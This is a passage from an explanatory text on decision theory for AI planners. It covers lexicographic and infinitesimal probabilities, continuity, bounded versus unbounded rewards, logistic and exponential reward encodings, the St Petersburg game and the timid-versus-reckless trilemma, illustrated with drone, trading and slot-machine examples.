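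An infinitesimal probability corrects the fixed-dynamics score because that score averages logarithms, and the logarithm of this probability is −ω. It does not correct the exact-inference score, which takes the logarithm after averaging. The direct route's average of exp(return) is ½ × 1 + ½ × exp(−ω), only infinitesimally more than ½, so its score is still about −0.69.

Infinitesimal probabilities can also describe beliefs instead of goals. *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) addresses two weaknesses of ordinary subjective expected utility. An agent can choose an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse, if it assigns probability 0 to the situations where they differ. Conditional probabilities are also undefined after an event of probability 0. The paper replaces the agent's single probability distribution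 with a ranked list of distributions. The agent uses the second distribution only when expected utilities under the first are equal.

A ranked list of distributions could handle cases where every option is forbidden. If every route crosses a no-fly zone, for example, conditioning on success divides 0 by 0. The first distribution could exclude these routes, and the second could allow them with weights that depend on their returns. The planner would use the second distribution only when no permitted route exists.

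Safety First gives a danger infinite stakes and an ordinary probability, so avoiding it overrides everything else, whereas lexicographic beliefs give it ordinary stakes and an infinitesimal probability, so it only breaks ties. If a model combines infinite stakes with an infinitesimal probability, the result depends on their relative sizes. For example, a crash with a loss of ω and a probability of 1/ω has an expected loss of exactly 1, which a fast enough route could outweigh.

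The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed a coarser alternative in the 1980s. His ranking functions give each possibility a whole number that measures how firmly the agent disbelieves it, with 0 for possibilities it takes seriously. The rank of "A or B" is the smaller of the ranks of A and B, and conditioning subtracts ranks where probability theory divides. A rank can be read as the power of an infinitesimal, so rank 2 is infinitely less likely than rank 1. Conditioning on surprising events is then well defined, but crash risks of one in a million and one half are both ordinary probabilities and so both have rank 0. Ranks alone would therefore tie the canal with the direct route, as minus infinity does.

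### Is it reasonable to give up continuity?

The usual defence of continuity appeals to ordinary behaviour. People cross busy roads to reach a bargain, and some drive without a seat belt to save a moment's trouble. They accept a small risk of death for a small gain, so death cannot be infinitely worse than missing a bargain.

Rabinowicz and Arrhenius, in *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005), reply that this shows only that accepting such risks can be reasonable. Rationality requires continuity only if refusing them is unreasonable. If a person may reasonably decide that a bargain is not worth any risk of death, however small, then rationality does not require continuity. For a designer, this makes the drone owner's ranking permissible but not obligatory.

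They consider a harder objection about repeated choices. Someone who turns down a dollar a million times, each time because of a one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ risk of disaster, gives up a million dollars to avoid a total risk of only about one in 10⁹⁹⁴. The policy looks expensive, but this does not show that it is inconsistent, because a person with lexicographic preferences would also refuse the whole million at that total risk.

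Many people reject continuity in extreme cases, where a small gain is set against a disaster, but accept it in easy cases, where the possible loss is small. The philosopher Larry Temkin argued that accepting it in the easy cases leads to accepting it in the extreme ones. Take 26 outcomes from A, a perfect day, to Z, death, each slightly worse than the one before. Suppose each outcome between A and Z is exactly as good as an even gamble on its neighbours. Then B is as good as an even gamble on A and C, and C is as good as an even gamble on B and D. Substituting the second gamble into the first and cancelling B by independence makes B as good as a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of D. Continuing down the list makes B as good as a 96% chance of A and a 4% chance of death.

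Rabinowicz and Arrhenius find a flaw in Temkin's argument but show that a better proof exists. Replacing an outcome with an equally good gamble is controversial, and they reach the same conclusion without that step by using a stronger form of continuity for easy cases. They suggest that the best response may be to doubt continuity even in easy cases, because it leads to a sorites, a paradox in which many harmless-looking steps end in an unacceptable result.

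A designer who adopts Safety First faces this problem in practice. Injuries range from a scraped knee to death in small steps, and the designer must choose the point at which trade-offs with speed stop. The axiom also makes all forbidden outcomes equally bad, so a crash that hurts one child is ranked the same as a crash that hurts ten. Hausner's theorem allows a finer version, where the first entry is the expected amount of harm. The owner would then accept a higher chance of a minor crash to reduce the chance of a major one, but would still accept no extra expected harm for speed.

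Under a strict priority, the second entry also rarely affects the choice, because two real routes almost never have exactly equal risks. The drone would fly for an extra hour to lower its crash risk by one in a trillion. If it estimated the risks by simulation, random errors in the estimates would often decide the choice. *Multiobjective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2015) calls a strict order too rigid because it rules out accepting a minimal risk for a large saving in cost. As Shakerinava and colleagues describe it, the paper's method allows each objective some slack, so the planner can accept a slightly worse result on the first to improve the second.

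Slack can make a planner's choice depend on plans it does not choose. Suppose the planner considers every plan whose risk is within 0.1 percentage points of the lowest and picks the one with the highest return. Given a plan with a risk of 0.15% and a return of 10, and another with a risk of 0.10% and a return of 5, it picks the first. If we add a third plan with no risk and a return of 0, the first plan falls outside the slack and the planner switches to the second. This cannot happen if the planner maximizes a fixed utility, whether that utility has one entry or several.

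Continuity also matters when several agents interact. *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* describes it as vital for proving that a game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Fishburn's *On the Foundations of Game Theory* shows that a two-player game with finitely many moves and exactly opposed interests may have no equilibrium when utilities are lexicographic.

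Suppose a prankster can launch a kite over the school that brings the drone down if it flies direct. The prankster must pay the drone's owner a fee to launch it. The owner wants first to avoid a crash and then to earn as much as possible, while the prankster wants first to cause a crash and then to keep the owner's earnings low. If there is any chance of a kite, the drone takes the detour. But if the drone is certain to take the detour, the prankster saves the fee by not launching. The direct flight is then safe, so the drone takes it, which leads the prankster to launch the kite, and the cycle repeats. With a finite penalty for a crash, the players could settle on stable probabilities for their moves. With lexicographic preferences they cannot, because any chance of a kite or a direct flight, however small, makes the other player respond with certainty.

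## Preferences with no best or no worst outcome

A lexicographic preference is hard to encode because no single number per outcome can represent it. Other preferences can be represented by numbers, but are hard to encode because those numbers have no limit. A trading program that could always make a larger profit has no best outcome, and if it trades with borrowed money, it may have no worst outcome either. The success probability may not exist if there is no upper limit. If only the lower limit is missing, the probability exists, but large losses may count for almost nothing.

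### Rewards with no upper limit

The linear and exponential encodings both need a maximum reward. Levine's version with factors uses exp(reward) as a weight, so it only needs the average of exp(reward) under the prior to be finite.

Suppose the program chooses a position x, which can be any number, and its prior over x is normal with mean 0 and variance σ². If the reward is x, the average of exp(x) is exp(σ²/2), which is finite for every σ². Conditioning moves the mean from 0 to σ² and leaves the variance unchanged. The program takes moderate positions even though larger ones have higher reward, because for large x the prior probability falls faster than exp(x) grows.

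If the reward is kx² instead, the prior times the weight is proportional to

exp(kx² − x²/(2σ²)) = exp(−(1/(2σ²) − k) × x²)

This has a finite total only if k is below 1/(2σ²). Then the average of exp(reward) is 1/√(1 − 2kσ²), and the variance of x after conditioning is σ²/(1 − 2kσ²). The table gives the values for σ² = 1.

| k | Average of exp(reward) | Variance of x after conditioning |
|---|---|---|
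| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 2.24 | 5 |
| 0.49 | 7.07 | 50 |
| 0.5 | Infinite | Undefined |

Moving the prior into the reward explains the limit on k. The combined reward is kx² − x²/(2σ²), plus a constant. If k is above 1/(2σ²), it grows without bound. If k equals 1/(2σ²), it is the same for every x, and no probability distribution is uniform over an infinite line. As with the preference distribution, whether the problem has an answer can depend on the unit of reward. With σ² = 1, a reward of 0.6x² gives an infinite total, but the same reward in units twice as large, 0.3x², gives a finite one.

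The condition is stricter for a prior that falls more slowly than a normal distribution. If the probability of a position above x is exp(−x), a reward of λx works only when λ is below 1. If that probability falls like 1/x², no positive λ works.

When the outcome depends on chance rather than on the program's choice, the condition affects only the exact-inference score. Suppose a game is to toss a coin until it lands heads, with a reward of 1 per toss. The game lasts n tosses with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the average reward is 2, which is also the score from a planner with fixed dynamics. But the average of exp(reward) is the sum of (e/2)ⁿ, or 1.36 + 1.85 + 2.51 + …, so the exact score is infinite. It becomes finite when each toss earns less than ln 2, or about 0.69. At 0.5 per toss, the exact score is 1.55 and the average reward is 1.

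### Rewards with no lower limit

The exponential encoding is defined even when rewards have no minimum, but the exact score then ranks risky options by the expected value of a utility, exp(r), that cannot fall below 0. Compared with a reward of 0, a loss of 10 lowers this utility by 0.99995, and a loss of 1,000 lowers it by almost exactly 1.

Suppose one trade has a 1% chance of losing 1,000 and otherwise earns 0. Its exact score is ln 0.99, or about −0.01. A trade with a 1% chance of losing 10 scores less than a millionth of a nat higher. The program would therefore choose a 1% chance of losing 1,000 over a 1.1% chance of losing 10. It would also refuse to pay 0.02 to remove the 1% chance of losing 1,000.

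The fixed-dynamics score counts every loss in full, so the two 1% risks lower the score by 10 and 0.1, and the program would give up as much as 10 to remove the larger one. The drawback is that a large enough loss can outweigh everything else, however improbable it is. If possible losses double each time their probability halves, the average is minus infinity, and the trade scores the same as every option that carries a risk of a forbidden outcome.

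A larger unit of reward brings the exact score closer to the average, but when losses have no limit, no single unit is large enough for all of them.

### Squashing the reward

Another option is to pass an unbounded reward through an increasing function whose values stay between 0 and 1. If the reward u is never negative, one such function is u/(1 + u). Because the function is increasing, it keeps the order of sure outcomes, but it can change choices under risk.

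An even chance of 0 or 10 averages 5, which is better than a sure reward of 3. After squashing, the sure reward has a success probability of 0.75, while the gamble has ½ × 10/11, or about 0.45. An even chance of 0 or a prize can never beat a sure reward of 1, however large the prize, because the gamble's success probability stays below ½.

We can weaken this effect by using u/(s + u), where s is a scale. In the example, the gamble ranks higher again when s is above 7.5. But a designer has to choose s, and for any s, squashing still changes the choice between some options with larger rewards.

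Squashing each step's reward separately also changes how rewards add up. Ten steps worth 1 each and a single step worth 10 have the same return, but their squashed totals are 5 and 0.91. Squashing the whole return avoids this, but the planner then has to keep track of how much reward it has already collected, as with most curved utilities.

The logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−r)) can turn rewards with no upper or lower limit into probabilities. It equals u/(1 + u) with u = exp(r), so it squashes the exponential weight u into the range between 0 and 1. It is close to exp(r) for very negative rewards, which makes the planner risk-seeking, and flattens out for large positive rewards, which makes the planner risk-averse. A planner that ranks options by their logistic success probability prefers an even chance of −3 or −7 to a sure −5, but if 10 is added to every reward, it prefers the sure 5 to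 the even chance of 3 or 7.

### What changed when a logistic function replaced the exponential

*Not all uncertainty is alike* tests the logistic encoding on a problem with normally distributed rewards. An agent repeatedly chooses one of several slot machines. Each machine has a hidden value that drifts over time, and each payout is that value plus random noise. Playing a machine earns money and gives information about its value.

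The paper first calculates the value of that information in a simpler problem, where the agent has one machine and can retire at any time on a fixed salary. It proves that the extra value of playing for information never falls when the drift increases and never rises when the noise increases. Drift makes fresh information useful, while noise makes each payout less informative.

The exponential encoding cannot reproduce the effect of noise. Averaging exp(payout) over noise of variance s gives exp(x + s/2), where x is the machine's hidden value. The factor exp(s/2) is the same for every x, so it cancels when we condition on success. With the logistic function, the average is approximately logistic(x/√(1 + πs/8)), so noise moves success probabilities towards ½. For a machine with hidden value 2, the probability is 0.88 without noise and about 0.65 with noise of variance 25.

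Under each encoding, the agent adds an exploration bonus to each machine's estimated value and plays the machine with the highest total. With the exponential encoding, the bonus is the variance of the agent's belief about the machine's value, divided by 1 − γ. If γ = 0.95 and the variance is 25, the bonus is 500. With the logistic encoding, the bonus grows at most as fast as the square root of the variance and cannot exceed about 4 in the same case.

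The paper compared these rules over 200 steps with four machines, averaging the results over 1,000 simulated runs. The table gives the discounted regret, the reward lost compared with always playing the best machine. For reference, it includes a rule that never explores and the upper confidence bound, a standard rule whose bonus here is twice the standard deviation of the agent's belief.

| Rule | Drift and noise both differ between machines | Mainly noise differs | Mainly drift differs |
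|---|---|---|---|
| No exploration | 59 | 85 | 323 |
| Exponential encoding | 164 | 197 | 551 |
| Upper confidence bound | 47 | 100 | 139 |
| Logistic encoding | 39 | 74 | 103 |

The paper attributes the exponential version's failure to its inability to distinguish drift from noise. This can't be the whole explanation, because the upper confidence bound does not distinguish them either and did much better. The size of the bonus probably matters more. The bonus depends on the unit of reward, so dividing all payouts by 100 would shrink it from 500 to 5 in the original units. A rescaled exponential version might therefore have done much better, though its bonus would still not account for noise correctly.

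The paper could compute the best possible policy in two settings, when the machines do not drift and when there are only two machines. In both, the logistic rule matched that policy within sampling error. The rule relies on several approximations, one of which removes a side effect of squashing. Without this approximation, the bonus would depend on whether a machine's estimated value is above or below 0, so adding a constant to every payout could change the agent's choices. The paper replaces the factor responsible with ½, so adding a constant does not affect the final rule.

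The agent's goal throughout was the ordinary discounted reward. The logistic function improved how the agent explored, but the results do not show that the function represents anyone's attitude to risk.

### Utility as the chance of beating a target

In the first section, we measured the utility of the robot's corridor by finding a gamble between the best and worst outcomes that is exactly as good as the corridor. The utility is the gamble's probability of the best outcome. Decision theorists call this method the standard gamble.

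Without a best outcome, we can choose a good reference outcome b with utility 1 and a bad one w with utility 0. For an outcome z better than b, we find the probability p at which a chance p of z, with w otherwise, is exactly as good as b for certain. The utility of z is then 1/p. For example, if someone is indifferent between b for certain and a one-in-1,000 chance of z, with w otherwise, z has a utility of 1,000. We can still measure every outcome, but the utilities can exceed 1, so they are no longer probabilities. They have an upper limit only if p never falls below some fixed positive number.

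Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, give a second reading that removes utility from the theory altogether. A utility function that rises from 0 to 1 has the same form as a cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that a random quantity is at most x. We can therefore treat U(x) as the probability that a random target V is at most x. The expected utility of a lottery X is then

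average of U(X) = P(X ≥ V)

which is the probability that the lottery does at least as well as the target. The target must be statistically independent of the lottery. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006) later characterised standard expected utility as the case where this independence holds.

They suggest three meanings for the target: what the person would get by declining the whole choice, an uncertain threshold for ruin, or what someone in that person's position could fairly expect. They admit that none fully convinces them.

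The encodings in earlier sections all fit this reading. Under the linear encoding, the target is equally likely to be anywhere between the minimum and maximum reward. Under the exponential encoding, it lies below the maximum by a random amount that averages 1 nat and is less than 1 nat 63% of the time. Castagnoli and Li Calzi explain risk aversion as the use of a pessimistic target, which is more likely to be low than high. The exponential encoding's target is more likely to be high than low, so a middling outcome usually falls short, which makes the planner risk-seeking.

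When the courier discovered express delivery, the maximum rose by 2, so the target also rose by 2, which multiplied all its old success probabilities by exp(−2). Castagnoli and Li Calzi prove that shifting the target scales every lottery's success probability by the same factor only if the utility is exponential.

If the utility is unbounded, no ordinary distribution can describe the target. A linear utility over all amounts of money would need a target spread evenly over an infinite line, which is an improper distribution because its total probability is infinite. Castagnoli and Li Calzi treat this distribution as shorthand. They argue that any realistic set of prizes has a largest and a smallest member, so we can rescale the utility between those two, as the linear encoding does with rewards.

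### The St Petersburg game and the case for a limit

Researchers in reinforcement learning often assume that rewards are bounded. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) assumes rewards between 0 and 1. Leike points out that we can rescale any bounded rewards to this range without changing the best policies, as long as the environment's probabilities add up to 1. Without a bound, the discounted sum of rewards may diverge. For example, with γ = 0.9 and a reward that starts at 1 and doubles at every step, the sum is 1 + 1.8 + 3.24 + … Leike adds that unbounded rewards also make the best action difficult to define in other ways.

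The classic example is the St Petersburg game. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins 2ⁿ if that happens on toss n. The average prize is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + …, or 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Someone who maximises the average prize should therefore pay any finite price to play, although the prize is 4 or less in three quarters of games.

Squashing the prize with u/(1 + u) gives the game a success probability of 0.76, the same as a sure prize of 3.25. Using the logarithm of the prize as the utility also gives the game a finite value, but the logarithm has no upper limit, so prizes of exp(2ⁿ) make the average utility infinite again. For any utility without an upper limit, we can make the average infinite by choosing prizes with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on. The earlier game with a reward of 1 per toss also has an infinite average utility under the exact-inference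 score, where the utility is exp(reward).

Besides justifying a high price, an infinite value can give someone a reason to swap one gamble for an identical one and then swap back. Suppose someone holds a ticket for one St Petersburg game and can swap it for a ticket to an independent, identical game. Whatever prize the first ticket pays will be finite, so on seeing it the holder would rather have the second ticket, whose value is still infinite. The holder knows this in advance and so has a reason to swap now, perhaps even for a fee. But because the tickets are identical, the holder would then have the same reason to swap back.

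Castagnoli and Li Calzi, citing Kenneth Arrow, also conclude that expected utility cannot rank all lotteries, because some have infinite expected utility. This conflicts with the completeness axiom. For example, a game that pays double the St Petersburg prizes is better than the original on every possible run, but both games have an infinite average payoff.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow unbounded utilities as long as each lottery has only finitely many outcomes. A stronger continuity axiom rules them out. Castagnoli and Li Calzi recall a 1972 result by Grandmont, whose axioms imply that utility is bounded. His continuity axiom requires that if every lottery in a convergent sequence is at least as good as a given option, the limiting lottery is too.

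Utility must be bounded if preferences are to carry over to the limit of a sequence of lotteries. Suppose instead that utilities can be as large as we like and that getting nothing has utility 0. A lottery with a 1/n chance of a prize with utility 2n, and nothing otherwise, has expected utility 2 for every n, so it is always better than a sure outcome with utility 1. But as n grows, the lotteries approach the certainty of getting nothing, which is worse than that outcome. Someone who rejects the bound has to say that ever-smaller chances of ever-larger prizes need not become worthless.

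Leonard Savage's axioms also derive a person's probabilities from their preferences. *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) shows that these axioms similarly imply choosing the action most likely to meet an uncertain target. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, this interpretation works only if Savage's utilities are bounded.

*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises Robert Aumann's argument that utility has an upper limit. Without one, for any probability, however small, some outcome would be so good that a person should give up a long and happy life for that chance of getting it. Aumann considered this absurd.

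That paper replies that the argument fails against infinite utilities, as opposed to unbounded ones. A long and happy life can have infinite utility and still be the best possible outcome, so a person has no reason to gamble it away. This is close to the lexicographic preferences of the previous section, except that the priority is to secure a gain instead of avoiding a loss. An ordinary success probability cannot represent such preferences, because if the long life gets probability 1, every outcome it infinitely outweighs gets probability 0, and the differences among those outcomes disappear.

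### The case against a limit

Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023) that accepting a limit has drawbacks too. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by 10 and lowers the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has a less than one in 10²¹ chance of getting 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years, and dies that night.

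"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" shows that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive properties. A reckless theory gives up any sure payoff, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large one. A timid theory sometimes refuses to accept a slightly lower probability of a payoff, however much larger the payoff becomes. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. A theory that is neither timid nor non-transitive must approve each exchange in some sequence where every step slightly lowers the probability and greatly increases the payoff. It must therefore approve the whole sequence, which makes it reckless.

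For theories that rank options by expected value, recklessness is the same as having no upper limit on value, and timidity is the same as having one. If there is no limit, then for any sure payoff and any chance p, some other payoff is worth more than 1/p times as much, so a chance p of getting it is better than the sure payoff.

Converting u years into a success probability of u/(1 + u) gives an example of timidity. The first four tickets, starting with the original, have overall success probabilities of 0.5, 0.908, 0.988 and 0.9960. The fifth has 0.9959, so the person keeps a 99.7% chance of 1,000 years and refuses a 99.6% chance of 10,000 years. If we measure u in days instead, the person stops after one exchange, at 10 years.

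Beckstead and Thomas argue that timid theories require implausibly extreme risk aversion and can make the best action depend on events in remote parts of space and time that nobody can influence. They also doubt that every kind of value has a limit, since additional years of a bad life, for example, do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate. But they argue that recklessness conflicts with plausible dominance principles, as in the St Petersburg case, even for people who reject expected utility. It also ranks any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above every guaranteed finite one.

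Every planner in this subject ranks options by a single number, so its ranking is transitive and must be timid or reckless. A planner can be one type for gains and the other for losses. Beckstead and Thomas define negative versions of both types for losses. A negatively timid person sometimes refuses to swap a possible loss for a much smaller one because the smaller one is slightly more probable. A negatively reckless person accepts a large certain loss to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger one. Ignoring entropy, the planners compare as follows.

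| Planner | Ever-larger gains | Ever-larger losses |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic encoding, ranked by success probability | Timid | Timid |
| Logistic encoding, fixed-dynamics score | Timid | Reckless |
| Weight of exp(reward), exact-inference score | Reckless | Timid |
| Weight of exp(reward), fixed-dynamics score | Reckless | Reckless |

The second row follows because the fixed-dynamics score averages the logarithm of the success probability. For the logistic function, that logarithm is at most 0 and almost equals the reward when the reward is very negative.

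The third row is the least attractive combination, because a planner using the exact score would accept very long odds for quite small gains. It would give up a sure reward of 100 for a one-in-a-trillion chance of 128, because the gain of 28 exceeds the natural logarithm of a trillion, which is about 27.6. A planner with fixed dynamics would take a gamble at those odds only if the prize were above 100 trillion.

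A designer can also accept a limit but place it far beyond the rewards the agent is likely to receive. With u/(s + u) and s at one million, rewards up to 1,000 keep their relative sizes to within 0.1%, so the planner treats ordinary risks almost exactly as it would under the original reward. But the success probabilities are then at most 0.001, so a planner that estimates them by simulation would need many more runs to tell its options apart.
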